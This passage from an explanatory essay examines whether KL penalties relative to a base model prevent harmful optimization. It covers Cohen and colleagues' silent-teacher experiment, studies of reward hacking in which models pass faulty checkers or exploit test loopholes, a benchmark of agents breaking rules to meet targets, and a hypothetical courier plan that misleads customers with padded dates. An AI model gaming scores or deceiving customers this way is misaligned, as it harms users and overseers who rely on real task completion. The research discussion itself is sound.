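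Staying close to the imitator also doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action and the imitator takes it 0.1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but the divergence from the agent to the people is infinite because the agent sometimes takes an action they never take.

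Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance (the largest gap in probability over any set of outcomes) a worse limit than KL divergence, so they don't blame KL divergence itself. If total variation distance is limited to 0.01, an agent can move 1% of its probability to the best-scoring action, even if the base model gave that action zero probability. They proved that under such a limit, only actions that maximize the expected score become more probable, even if the base model is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A finite limit on KL divergence rules out actions the base model gives zero probability, because they would make the divergence infinite. This helps less than it might seem for language models, because without truncation they give every text some probability.

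### Tests and replies

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and was rewarded for positive replies from the student. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base model. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment scorer counted as neutral, so the agent kept collecting middling rewards. Most of the KL divergence accumulated in the first few turns. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's conversations 88.7% of the time.

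A budget of 10 nats still produced many silent replies. That budget is enough to raise a probability of one in 22,000 to certainty, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations are silent in this way even that often. The experiment is good evidence that a model can give simple, unhuman behaviour enough probability for an optimizer to adopt it within its budget. It doesn't show that strategies with near-maximal reward are usually simple, as they acknowledge. Language models are also at best rough approximations of the ideal imitator in the proof.

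As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any still-plausible hypothesis, and requests help from a person when these probabilities add up to too little. If the true description of the trusted person is among those hypotheses, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the person. Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues also accept that preventing radically unhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

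On the LessWrong page for the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter argued that people might happily reward a system for curing malaria by steps they would never have taken themselves. Another suggested applying the KL penalty to high-level summaries as well as to tokens, which comes close to measuring divergence over strategies. In another forum discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter suspected that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural, so a model could still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that end in cheating. This suspicion is reasonable when the limit on divergence is loose, but a strict limit on total divergence over texts would also constrain strategies.

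Later work on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, has looked at whether the base model's habits predict what training produces. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from the theoretical optimum of training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(s) \propto P(s)\, e^{r(s)/\beta}$$

Two texts with the same reward $r$ keep the probability ratio they had under the base model. If hiring drivers is 600,000 times as probable as quoting later dates and both get full marks, it stays 600,000 times as probable. But a higher score can outweigh a low base probability. If quoting later dates scores 1, hiring drivers scores 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.02, the ratio shifts by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, which makes quoting later dates about 120,000 times as probable as hiring drivers.

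Real training can depart from the formula even when scores are equal. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. Wrong answers began as 12.8% of rewarded answers. Their share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, and averaged 16% when it accepted the same wrong answer on all of them. The 16% average is uncertain because one of ten runs pulled it up, but at three times the learning rate, the share rose by 60 percentage points.

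In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. Models that exploited a loophole more often at the start sometimes took longer to exploit it in half their answers, and some that rarely exploited it at first quickly learned to. A low starting probability is therefore poor evidence that further optimization won't find a strategy.

### Rare but good, common but harmful

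A circle packing that beats the record is probably rare under the base model. If 5% of samples contained it, someone drawing a few dozen samples would have found it already. A proof that mathematicians have missed for decades is probably rare for the same reason. Being rare doesn't make either one dangerous, and a computer can check that the circles don't overlap or that each step of the proof follows.

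Harmful shortcuts can be common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. The models already produced such programs before training, and their share of the output didn't grow over 400 training steps. In one model family, about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed a stricter set of tests had real bugs, and the rest failed for other reasons or remained unresolved. Sampling each problem 16 times before training predicted fairly well where the faulty rewards would occur. A check that looked only for rare outputs would have missed these programs.

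Agents can also take harmful shortcuts without any search over plans. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) consists of 40 scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. The models often rated their own actions as unethical when reviewing them afterwards. Reviewing a plan's content can therefore catch some plans that the model would readily carry out.

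Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a numerical example in which a smaller change from the base model is the more harmful one. The base model produces three outputs equally often. All are worthless, but a faulty score gives the second one full marks. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 produces a divergence of 0.28 nats and makes the overrated output rarer. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 produces a divergence of only 0.013 nats but makes that output more common. In another of Wahi's examples, the base model already produces a worthless output half the time, and selecting by a score that overrates it makes results worse than the base model's from the start.

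The courier's plan could easily be of this common kind. Suppose the base model proposes misleading customers with later dates in 5% of fresh attempts. A search over 100 samples would then have a 99.4% chance of including at least one such plan, and a rule that flagged only improbable strategies would not flag it. But the plan would bring no parcel sooner, and customers would wait longer than they had to because they planned around false dates. The company would find this out by comparing actual arrival times before and after, which doesn't require class probabilities.

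There is some reason to think the real figure would be closer to 5% than to one in a million. In *Where did the time go?*, Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem found that more than half of the increase in posted flight durations on US domestic routes came from airlines adding more padding to their schedules. People have presumably written a good deal about this practice, and a language model could apply the idea to parcels. Padding can also be honest if the old schedules were too optimistic, so whether the same strategy is harmful may depend on the company.

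How much a plan's rarity should raise the estimated chance that it is harmful depends on how often harmful search results are rare and how often harmless ones are. Nobody seems to have measured either rate. Suppose 10% of search results are harmful, and 60% of those have a probability below one in a million. If 40% of the harmless results are also that rare, finding that a plan is rare raises the chance that it is harmful from 10% to only 14%. If just 1% of harmless results are that rare, the chance rises to 87%. A search for new ideas is probably closer to the first case, since its good results should be unusual too.

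### Fewer precedents

A better argument for caution is that reviewers have less experience to draw on when a plan is rare. If ten comparable companies had used a plan without serious harm, the calculation for samples with no hits shows that its rate of serious harm could still be as high as 26%. With no precedents, the calculation sets no limit. Scores may also be less reliable for unfamiliar plans. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes best-of-n selection by subtracting a penalty that is larger for less typical responses, because a learned score may be accurate only for typical ones. For the courier, such a penalty would have to respond to unusual strategies and ignore unusual phrasing, and it would also lower the score of a brilliant new routing scheme.

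The base model's probability is only a rough indicator of how many precedents a strategy has. Quoting later dates might be rare in answers about couriers but routine among airlines, and the silent teacher example shows that a model can assign noticeable probability to something people hardly ever do. Reviewers would do better to look for precedents directly and treat a low class probability as a reason to start.

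A near-zero result is a reason to review a plan more closely when nobody can check its effects beforehand and the company can't easily undo them. It is a weak reason to reject the plan, and it doesn't justify reviewing common plans less carefully.

The table lists what the courier's analysts could claim from four possible findings. Each claim applies only to the reference distribution they sampled from.

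| Finding | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit only: no hits in 2,000 samples | With a reliable judge and 95% confidence, at most 0.15% of fresh attempts use the strategy | Whether the probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion |
| Measured tiny value: about one in a million, with several altered models in agreement | A fresh attempt would almost never use the strategy | Whether the estimate missed a route, and whether the plan does harm |
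| Substantial value: 5% of samples | The base model proposes the strategy without search | Whether the plan does harm |
| Rare only under a fine description: 0.5% for later dates, one in a million for the extreme version | The extreme version is rare, but quoting later dates is not | Whether ordinary plans are equally rare at the same level of detail |
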